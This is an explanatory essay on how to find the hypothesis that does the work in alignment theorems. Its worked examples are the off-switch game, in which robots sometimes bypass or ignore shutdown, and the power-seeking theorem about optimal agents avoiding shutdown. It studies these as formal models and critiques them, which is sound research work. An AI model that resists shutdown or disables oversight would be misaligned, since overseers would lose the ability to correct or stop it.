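# Alignment theorems whose hypotheses carry the conclusion: how to find the assumption that does the work

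## When a theorem's hypotheses carry its conclusion

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of their work is experimental, but in some of it they describe an idealised agent or human mathematically and prove what follows. In these theorems, as in any other, the conclusion follows from certain assumed conditions, called hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, the theorem doesn't establish whether the conclusion holds.

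Three such theorems often come up in arguments about advanced AI. The first is that optimal agents tend to seek power. The second, a "no free lunch" result, is that nobody can infer an agent's values from its behaviour alone. The third is that two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question can lead a much weaker judge to the right answer. The proofs are correct, but people who accept them still disagree about what they show for real AI systems. Most of that disagreement is about the hypotheses.

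In every valid theorem the hypotheses entail the conclusion, because that is what a proof establishes. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, assumes a right angle, and this isn't a flaw. So a critic who says that a theorem "assumes what it sets out to prove" must mean something more than entailment. Critics mean at least four different things by it, and each calls for a different answer.

Sometimes the conclusion nearly restates a hypothesis. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an example by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose the agent is indifferent to interfering with the button as such, and prefers what it predicts will happen if the button stays unpressed. Then it reliably chooses to prevent the pressing. The proof adds little to the hypothesis, since preventing the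 press just raises the probability of the outcome that the agent is assumed to prefer. The theorem is still useful because it identifies which preference causes the trouble. But a sceptic about shutdown resistance probably doubts that AI systems will have that preference, and would need a separate argument that they will.

A conclusion can also be very different from its hypotheses and still fail when one of them changes slightly. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and he wanted crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic. Hansen (2016) discusses this alongside Dani Rodrik's notion of a "critical" assumption, which can be tested by modifying the assumption in an arguably more realistic direction and checking whether the conclusion changes in substance. If it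 does, the theorem's defender has to find a more robust version or argue that the original assumption was realistic.

In other cases the mathematics is robust, and the dispute is about whether the theorem applies to the real thing it is cited about, such as a trained AI model or a human judge. This real thing is the target system. Applying the theorem to it requires a bridge claim, which is the claim, not established by the proof, that the target system satisfies the hypotheses closely enough. *Failure might imply existential catastrophe*, a forum post that defends formal arguments for AI safety, grants in a parenthesis that this is "a non trivial assumption". Settling it requires evidence about the target system, which checking the proof can't provide.

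The last complaint is more about how people read and describe theorems than about the theorems themselves. The paper states a hypothesis clearly, but the usual one-line summary leaves it out. Adding it back is easy, although people tend to repeat the shorter version more.

All four complaints usually stem from a carrying hypothesis, which is a hypothesis that settles most of the disputed question by itself. Doubt about the conclusion then becomes doubt about the hypothesis. A theorem with a carrying hypothesis can be true, deep and useful, but it cannot persuade someone who rejects that hypothesis.

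### The steps of the examination

The carrying hypothesis is not always the one that looks most suspicious, so it helps to search for it in a fixed order.

1. Write out the statement in full, with every hypothesis and every "for all" and "there exists".
2. Remove the hypotheses one at a time, or weaken them, and note which removal takes the conclusion with it.
3. Read the proof and mark the line where each hypothesis does its work.
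4. Add assumptions back, and look for the smallest addition that changes the result.
5. Ask what the agents in the theorem must compute, and whether any real system could compute it.
6. Trace the assumptions of repaired versions. A repair often swaps one hypothesis for another.
7. Decide what the theorem may be used for.

The later sections first use the power-seeking theorem to show how to write out the statement and remove hypotheses. They then use the no-free-lunch result to show how to read the proof and add assumptions back, and the debate theorems to illustrate computation and repair. They end with the question of use, including the defence of idealised models.

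### States, actions, rewards and optimal policies

Many alignment theorems concern agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. A robot in a small house can illustrate the model's parts.

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in. The robot's states are the hall, the stairs, the study and the attic. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. From the hall the robot can enter the study or step onto the stairs, from the stairs it can climb to the attic, and in the study and the attic it can only stay. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. For example, the robot could slip on the stairs one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

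A *policy* specifies which action the agent takes in each state, for example "from the hall, enter the study; in the study, stay". A *reward function* assigns each state, or each pair of state and action, a number that determines how good it is for the agent. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the study, 2 for each step in the attic, and 0 for each step in the hall or on the stairs.

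*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after two steps is worth 0.81 now.

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on total expected reward, discounted in this way. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and never slips. Going to the study earns γ/(1−γ) in total, and going to the attic, which takes one step longer, earns 2γ²/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 these totals are 9 and 16.2, so the optimal policy is to go to the attic. At γ = 0.4 they are about 0.67 and 0.53, so it is to go to the study. Whether a policy is optimal therefore depends on the reward function and the discount factor. The definition does not specify how an agent would come to have such a policy.

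### The off-switch game

The first worked example is a small theorem from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper addresses the worry that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, likes to put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper proposes a robot that works for a human without knowing exactly what the human wants.

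The game has a single round. The robot is considering an action that would give the human some utility U, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch, and act at once for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0. Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot has no separate interests to protect.

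Suppose the human always decides correctly, permitting the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields max(U, 0), with an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not ask must choose between acting and switching off before it knows U, so the best expected value it can get is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse, because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot also thinks the action might be good and might be bad, deferring is strictly better. "The Off-Switch Game" likens this to a classical result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value.

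Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. At p = 0.6, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human cancels the action in the 40 percent of cases where it would do harm. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good does slightly better by deferring, with an expected value of 9.9 instead of 9.8.

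The robot's uncertainty is useful in this game only because the human's choice carries information about U. In an ordinary Markov decision process, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent can replace a distribution over reward functions with its average and behave exactly as before. If the robot did that here, it would treat the action as certain to be worth +2, and it would have nothing to learn from the human's choice.

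### When the human makes mistakes

The step that does the work is easy to find, since it is the one that turns the payoff of deferring into max(U, 0). It needs a human who never errs. So let the human be right with probability q instead, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains 10 when the action is good and the human permits it, which has probability pq. It loses 10 when the action is bad and the human permits it anyway, which has probability (1−p)(1−q). Deferring therefore yields

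10pq − 10(1−p)(1−q) = 10(p + q − 1),

while acting yields 10(2p − 1). For p of at least one half, deferring is at least as good as acting only when q is at least p. (Below one half the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and the human has to be right with probability at least 1−p.)

| Chance p that the action is good | Human's reliability q | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
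| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.5 |

A robot deciding alone picks the right option with probability p, and the human picks it with probability q. The robot should leave the decision to whichever of them is more likely to be right. A human who is right nine times in ten therefore keeps control of an unsure robot, with p below 0.9, but loses control of a confident one, with p above 0.9. Setting q to 1 makes the human at least as likely to be right as any robot, so the hypothesis that the human is reliable carries the conclusion that the human keeps control.

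How reliable the human must be also depends on the stakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula in which gains and losses can differ in size, and the human's reliability can differ between good and bad actions. If an action has probability p = 0.9 of being good, with a gain of 10 if it is good and a loss of 50 if it is bad, acting is worth 4. Deferring to a human who is right only 65 percent of the time is worth slightly more, at 4.1. When a mistaken action does much more harm than a missed opportunity, even a mediocre overseer is worth consulting. The result can therefore be adapted to more realistic assumptions, which counts in its favour, but it still depends on the human's reliability. The same dependence appears in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), which recasts the game with two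 probabilities, one for the robot's belief and one for the human's rationality.

None of this would surprise Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who prove a good deal of it themselves. They show that if the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational. They then drop the perfect human. In their noisy model the human errs often when little is at stake and seldom when a lot is, and a parameter β sets how noisy she is. The robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ for its slope, and C for the event that the human overrules the robot's own best guess. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

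Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. The other term is the gain from the human permitting better actions more often, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. If the human's noise stays fixed while σ shrinks towards zero, the gain vanishes but the loss does not (unless μ is exactly zero), so a sufficiently confident robot stops deferring to any human who is at all noisy.

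"The Off-Switch Game" argues that this is sometimes the right outcome. For example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The paper also warns designers against simply making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates leaves its off switch working but is of little use.

A year later, several of the same researchers took the point further in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In its model, the human gives an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it while learning what she wants from the orders themselves. She knows her own preferences but may give orders that serve them badly. The main analysis treats the steps as independent rounds, and there the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the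 human is rational. The "only if" half is stronger than anything in the off-switch paper, because it makes a rational human necessary for perfect obedience from an optimal robot, as well as sufficient. Assuming a rational human in this model is therefore equivalent to assuming that the optimal robot obeys.

Milli and colleagues see some disobedience as beneficial, because a robot that overrules bad orders can do better for its owner than one that always obeys. They also ran simulations, with ten actions per round, in which the robot's model of the human was wrong. A robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could end up doing worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included superfluous features erred towards obedience and still did well. They recommend aiming in the long run for robots that judge when to obey, and in the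 meantime making sure that robots err towards obedience.

### The other hypotheses

A human who "always decides correctly" satisfies two conditions at once. She chooses well given what she knows, and she knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the good choosing and drop the knowledge. In their example a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

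| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking, since the worst that can happen is a loss of 1, and asks only about the new code, which might crash the machine. This averages 7/4, more than any other pair of policies achieves. So even though the human is perfectly rational and the assistant has no goals but hers, the best plan has it act without asking her half the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the human's information already covers whatever the robot's observations reveal about the situation, some optimal plan has the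 robot always defer, as in the old result. But people worry about shutdown mainly with AI systems that know more than they do.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, names three further hypotheses, all about the robot: it maximises expected utility, it is certain that it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule (conditionalising on what it learns), and it has perfect access to the human's actual preferences. Relaxing the last hypothesis even slightly can overturn the conclusion. In Neth's example, a robot assistant, Rob, decides whether to book a hotel for Alice, and its estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. With these numbers, if noise reverses Alice's answer a little more than 1.2 percent of the time, booking without asking becomes the better choice. A more confident robot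 gains less from asking, so a lower error rate is enough to make asking the worse choice.

Neth also notes that nothing in current AI architectures obviously corresponds to a rule such as "maximise expected utility". This is a doubt about the bridge claim, and Carey's (2017) *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* centres on it. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework for the off-switch game.) Carey gives the robot a 10 percent chance of a programming error, a wrong sign in its model of the human's rewards. The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but under its mistaken model one action looks best whatever she wants, so it ignores the order to shut down. In half of the faulty cases the human loses 50, which makes her expected payoff from the whole game negative however she plays. If a robot with the same fault has a hard-coded shutdown response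 and cannot bypass the button, her expected gain is 0.9.

Carey accepts that the theorem applies if the designers have made no errors in the robot's prior or reward model. But he argues that people want an off switch for when something has gone wrong, and in that case the hypothesis is likely to be false. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He seems right that they don't provide a safety guarantee, but uncertainty about the objective still gives a well-built robot a reason to listen. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) supports this more modest lesson using a model in which the robot learns from the choices of a human of limited rationality. In that model, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

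Summaries vary a good deal in how many of these conditions they keep. Russell's (2017) slides for a workshop talk first gave the condition that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes by her true objective, and then the theorem that it is in the robot's interest to allow it. The slides of Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, stated the theorem as "robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off", with no condition on the human beside it, although a later slide described real humans as "computationally limited, irrational". Russell may well have supplied the condition aloud, but someone who sees only the slide will think the theorem is much stronger than the one in the paper. A summary can keep the conditions and still be short. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says in a few sentences that the robot's uncertainty must be calibrated, that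 it must treat the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals, and that it may prefer to disable the switch if it can learn the same things elsewhere.

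## Stating exactly what the power-seeking theorem proves

"Optimal agents tend to seek power" summarizes a long statement in which "power" and "tend" have technical meanings that differ somewhat from their ordinary ones. The first step of the examination, writing the statement out in full, therefore takes more work here than it did for the off-switch game.

Before the theorem, Omohundro (2008) argued informally in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first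 example is self-preservation, which usually helps an agent achieve goals that extend into the future, even if the agent places no value on its own survival.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that the thesis joins: that certain things are useful for many goals, and that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

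In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to state the informal claim mathematically. They replace "intelligent agent" with an optimal policy, "goal" with a reward function, "power" with a quantity they call POWER, and "a wide range of goals" with a precise sense of "most".

### Options in a small environment

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a deterministic environment of eight states. From the start state, the agent can enter a shutdown state, a left room or a right room, and it can never leave the one it enters. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. In the right room, the agent can stay in R1 or R2 indefinitely or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must go to L1 at the next step.

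The *state visit distribution* of a policy π from a state s records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted:

f(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ × (the probability of being in each state at step t).

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent starts in L1. If it stays there, it makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to L1. If it alternates, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward.

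F(s) is the set of all visit distributions that some policy can produce from s, and it formally represents the agent's options. Some options are not the single best choice under any reward function. Alternating between R1 and R2 is one of these, because staying in the better of the two is at least as good. Turner and colleagues write F_nd(s) for the options that remain after removing these "dominated" ones.

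### POWER

Let Vᵣ(s, γ) be the value of an optimal policy from s under the reward function r, and let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. The paper's Definition 5.2 is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[Vᵣ(s, γ) − r(s)],

where the expectation is over reward functions r drawn from D. The definition subtracts r(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts a discounted total into a weighted average per step, so that the figure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is thus the average, over possible goals, of how well an agent could do from s if it acted optimally for each goal.

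Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent gets the same reward forever, so POWER is the mean of one draw, which is 1/2. From R1 it can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 is better, so POWER is the mean of the larger of two draws, 2/3. L1 falls between them. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step, and POWER works out at

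(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is about 0.611 at γ = 0.5 and 0.588 at γ = 0.9. It falls as γ rises because being able to pick the better state for the next step matters less to a more patient agent.

An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition only compares actions, so there is no threshold above which an agent counts as power-seeking.

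### What "most" means

The ranking in this example depends on the distribution D. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to the others, shutdown has the highest possible POWER and R1 has none. A claim that R1 offers more power "in general" therefore has to cover a range of distributions, and Turner and colleagues do this with permutations.

A permutation reassigns the rewards among the states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that permutations can produce from it. For example, the reward function that gives 1 to R1 and 0 to the other states has an orbit of eight members, one for each state that could hold the 1. A distribution D over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions produced by applying each permutation to every reward function D covers. A single known reward function is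 the special case in which D puts all its probability on that function.

Now let f₁ and f₂ be any two quantities that depend on D, such as the POWER of two states. By Definition 6.5, f₁ ≥most f₂ when, for *every* distribution D in the class under discussion,

|{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|.

Within each orbit, at least as many members rank f₁ strictly higher as rank f₂ strictly higher. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that f₁ cannot lose, but f₁ can tie. In the eight-member orbit above, with any γ between 0 and 1, going left is the better first move for the three members with the 1 in the left room, and going right is better for the three with the 1 in the right room. Neither move has an advantage for the other two members, so the vote is tied.

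A different orbit distinguishes between the two moves. In this orbit, one state has a reward of −1 and the other seven have 0. If the penalty is at the right entrance, left is the better move, because an agent going right has to pass through it. If the penalty is at the left entrance or L1, right is better, because an agent going left can't avoid either state. A penalty anywhere else makes no difference between the two moves. Right is therefore better for two of the orbit's eight reward functions, and left for one.

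Thorstad explains the relation correctly in words ("at least as many") but prints a strict inequality between the two counts. Under that version, the relation would never hold between any two states or actions, because it must hold for every distribution, including the one that always yields a reward function giving all states the same reward. That function's orbit has one member and both counts are zero, so the strict inequality fails. Thorstad also requires that D cover only finitely many reward functions, whereas the original requires only bounded rewards and so allows the uniform distribution in the worked example.

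### The two results that hold at every discount factor

One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay in L1" into "stay in R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" into "alternate between R1 and R2". Both results are options at R1, so F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1). F(R1) also has an option left over, moving to R2 and staying there.

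**Proposition 6.6** concerns states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

If F_nd(s) has an option left over after the copying, the reverse relation fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

**Proposition 6.9** concerns actions. Suppose the options that begin with action a at s contain a copy of those that begin with a′. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions. And if the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then

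P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ),

where P(s, a, γ) is the probability, for a reward function drawn from D, that some optimal policy takes a at s. In the small environment, going right meets both conditions when compared with going left.

The proof pairs up reward functions. Take one under which L1 is better than R1, apply the swap, and R1 comes out ahead. Here is a case at γ = 0.5, with POWER computed for a single known reward function:

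| Rewards at L1, L2, R1, R2 | POWER at L1 | POWER at R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 3, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2, 8 (the same, swapped) | 3 | 8 |
| 2, 8, 2, 8 (unchanged by the swap) | 6 | 8 |

In the first row, L1 ranks above R1. The swap gives the right room the rewards that the left room had. An agent at R1 can then do anything the agent at L1 could do before, so it does at least as well. Here it does better, because it can stay at the reward of 8 instead of returning to it every other step. The agent at L1 now does no better than the agent at R1 did before. The values for L1 after the swap, R1 before, L1 before and R1 after are, in that order, 3 ≤ 3 < 6 ≤ 8, and the same inequalities hold for any reward function that ranks L1 above R1.

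The swap never sends two reward functions to the same one, so every member of an orbit that ranks L1 higher has its own counterpart that ranks R1 higher. The first group therefore cannot outnumber the second. It can be smaller, because the reward function in the third row ranks R1 higher and the swap leaves it unchanged. The same argument applies to distributions, with averages in place of single values.

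Proposition 6.9 contains two separate results, one about POWER and one about the probability of being optimal, but the phrase "tend to seek power" doesn't distinguish them. Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that the action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In their example, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER of 2/3, but with uniform rewards the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how much an agent can gain, while the probability of being optimal counts only how often an action is best. For many goals, the optimal action is then the one that leads to less POWER.

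### The results about average reward

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require whole futures to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Their main theorem has a weaker requirement because it concerns only the agent's average reward per step over an unlimited future, which doesn't depend on what happens before the agent reaches its final pattern of behaviour.

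A *recurrent state distribution* is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. Six are possible from the start of the small environment: the agent can stay in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2, or it can split its time evenly within either room.

**Theorem 6.13** compares two sets X and X′ of these long-run patterns. Suppose that X contains a copy of X′, and that the patterns in X and X′ share no states with any other undominated pattern. Then

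P(X, average) ≥most P(X′, average),

where P(X, average) is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in a pattern in X.

**Corollary 6.14** applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If at least one other such state exists, then for most distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in that state. If at least two others exist, the reverse relation does not hold.

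The corollary is about where agents end up. A robot could stand idle in the middle of a room. The corollary implies that robots with the highest average reward tend not to stay at that particular spot, though they may well cross it. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that ends up elsewhere must have avoided shutdown.

Thorstad's simplified version drops the restriction to average reward. He writes that in the small environment, for any discount factor γ, right beats left and left beats shutdown in the "most" sense. The second claim is false for γ between 0 and 1. In the orbit with a single penalty of −1, a penalty at the left entrance or at L1 makes shutdown better, and only a penalty at shutdown makes left better, so shutdown is better in two cases and left in one. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply, since no option in the left room matches "arrive and stay put from the first step". With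 average reward, the passing penalty at the entrance no longer counts, so each option is better in one case and the relation holds. Thorstad's main objections don't depend on this error, but it shows how much the claim about shutdown depends on average reward.

"Most" here means at least half of each orbit, counting ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this to three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in an eight-state toy environment. The agent can stay forever in four of the states: shutdown, L1, R1 and R2. Shutdown is the single best outcome only if its reward is the highest of the four, which happens in at most a quarter of the permutations.

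### The Pac-Man example

Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules of movement but discard its score and allow any assignment of rewards to screens. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. In their example, the player dies at once by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going another way. The corollary implies that policies with the highest average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the real score.

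This conclusion is narrower than "the player tends to stay alive". Each game-over screen shows a different final position, so dying later in another place ends in a different terminal state. The corollary groups those later deaths with survival as alternatives to immediately dying on the left. The 2021 result also guarantees only that avoiding immediate death is optimal for at least half of reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli raise the possibility that immediate death is optimal for only one in a million.

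### Where a reward distribution enters

None of the results specifies a particular probability distribution over the goals an AI system might have, so what critics often say, that the theorem assumes a distribution, needs some qualification.

| Result | What it compares | Distributions covered | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | All with bounded rewards | Any γ |
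| Proposition 6.9, first half | POWER after two actions | All with bounded rewards | Any γ |
| Proposition 6.9, second half | Chance that each action is optimal | All | Any γ |
| Theorem 6.13 | Chance that each set of long-run patterns is optimal | All | Average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | One resting state against everything else | All | Average reward only |

The boundedness condition only ensures that the averages in the definition of POWER exist. The uniform distribution appears in the worked example but in none of the statements. Because "all" includes distributions concentrated on a single point, the results about optimal actions apply to the orbit of one known reward function, with no uncertainty about goals.

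The theorem's counting rule gives every member of an orbit equal weight. That weighting is a choice, and an accurate criticism of the theorem's assumptions would address it.

The counting becomes ordinary probability in one case, when D draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, as in the uniform example. Permuting the states then leaves D unchanged, so its orbit has one member and "f₁ ≥most f₂" reduces to f₁ ≥ f₂. Someone who believed, beyond what the theorem states, that an AI system's rewards were drawn this way could conclude that the system is at least as likely to prefer right to left as the reverse.

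### "Most permutations" and "most likely"

Without such an addition, "most" implies nothing about probability. Thorstad describes an agent in the small environment that values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the other states at 0. Permuting these values gives 1,680 different reward functions. With average reward, shutdown is the single best outcome for 321 of them, or 19 percent. The agent still chooses shutdown every time, because it acts only on its own values.

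Treating the 19 percent as a forecast requires assuming that the agent was equally likely to end up with any reward function in the orbit. That is an assumption about how designers specify and train AI systems, and the model includes neither designers nor training. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but does little to make the person more likely to commit one.

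Turner and colleagues warn about this themselves. In footnote 3 they say that their sense of "most" counts orbit members equally, although in practice designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. In section 7 they say that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the theorem's conditions hold. They add that there is prior information, since "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", but they think it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They don't prove this last claim, which is the one that people worried about AI most need.

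In the same section, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources", to the detriment of other agents. The small environment and the Pac-Man example each have only one agent, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether or when POWER-seeking disempowers others. In the conclusion, they write, "Our results do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power."

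### The hypotheses to test

Written out in full, the results and their application to shutdown rest on seven conditions:

| Hypothesis | Where it is needed |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in | Everywhere |
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Everywhere, including the definition of POWER |
| Rewards depend only on the current state | Everywhere |
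| Every member of an orbit counts equally | Everywhere that "most" appears |
| The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one | Everywhere, though Theorem 6.13 and its corollary need it only for long-run patterns |
| Shutdown is a single terminal state | The application to shutdown |
| The agent maximises average reward | Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 |

The condition on shutdown is a choice about how to model a real situation, so a reader who looks only at the formal statements will miss it. The condition on optimal policies is explicit, but it affects the meaning of POWER as well as the agent's behaviour. Turner and colleagues remark in an appendix that some policy would have the reader of their paper pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They sketch a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent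 knows about. In their example, an agent that hasn't found two rare actions among an astronomical number has more of this practical power in one state, while the original definition ranks another state higher.

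## Removing the power-seeking theorem's hypotheses one at a time

The second step is to change one hypothesis, keep the others, and see what happens to the conclusion. Showing that the conclusion is false without the hypothesis requires a counterexample. In several of the cases below, the theorem still holds, but the claim about AI systems that people draw from it fails.

### Equal counting

Suppose an agent can end up in one of three ways: it dies, it survives and has a cherry forever, or it survives and has an apple forever. Its rewards for these outcomes are 3, 2 and 1, in any of six possible orders, and it cares only about the long run.

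| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Weight under equal counting | Weight after biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Death | 1/6 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Death | 1/6 | 45% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Cherry | 1/6 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Cherry | 1/6 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple | 1/6 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Apple | 1/6 | 2.5% |

An agent prefers survival in four of the six orders. Suppose training gives the two orders that favour death 90 percent of the probability, as in the last column. The theorem still holds, because four orders still favour survival and only two favour death. But an agent produced by this training has only a 10 percent chance of preferring survival.

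The conclusion can hold even if the weights aren't exactly equal. The proof pairs each reward function that favours death with another in which death and the cherry have swapped rewards. If training makes the second member of each pair at least as likely as the first, then survival is at least as likely as death to be the best outcome. In the table, the first member of each pair has a weight of 45 percent and the second has 2.5 percent, so this weaker condition fails too. Whether it holds for a real AI system depends on how training shapes the system's goals, which is most of what people disagree about. Equal counting is therefore a carrying hypothesis whenever someone cites the theorem to show that AI systems will probably avoid shutdown.

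### The single shutdown state

Suppose we keep equal counting and only describe shutdown in more detail, replacing death with eight harmless end states, such as eight positions in which a robot could be parked and powered down. Two of the ten end states now involve survival. If all ten have different rewards, survival is best in 20 percent of the permutations, compared with 67 percent before.

The corollary about resting states still holds for each individual parked position, so for most reward functions some other end state is at least as good. But Theorem 6.13, which compares sets of long-run patterns, now favours the eight parked positions over the two fruits, because the larger set contains a copy of the smaller.

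Thorstad develops this kind of case into what he calls the Dreamland Problem. He takes the eight-state environment with the two rooms and replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave. Within it, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states are enough, provided the agent can also stay in each of them. By Turner and colleagues' own result, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room, at every discount factor.

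Thorstad thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix, since designers can build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply. But if the agent treats a thousand ways of counting sheep as one outcome, the number of states in a region doesn't reliably predict whether the agent will go there, and the case for shutdown avoidance relied on that number.

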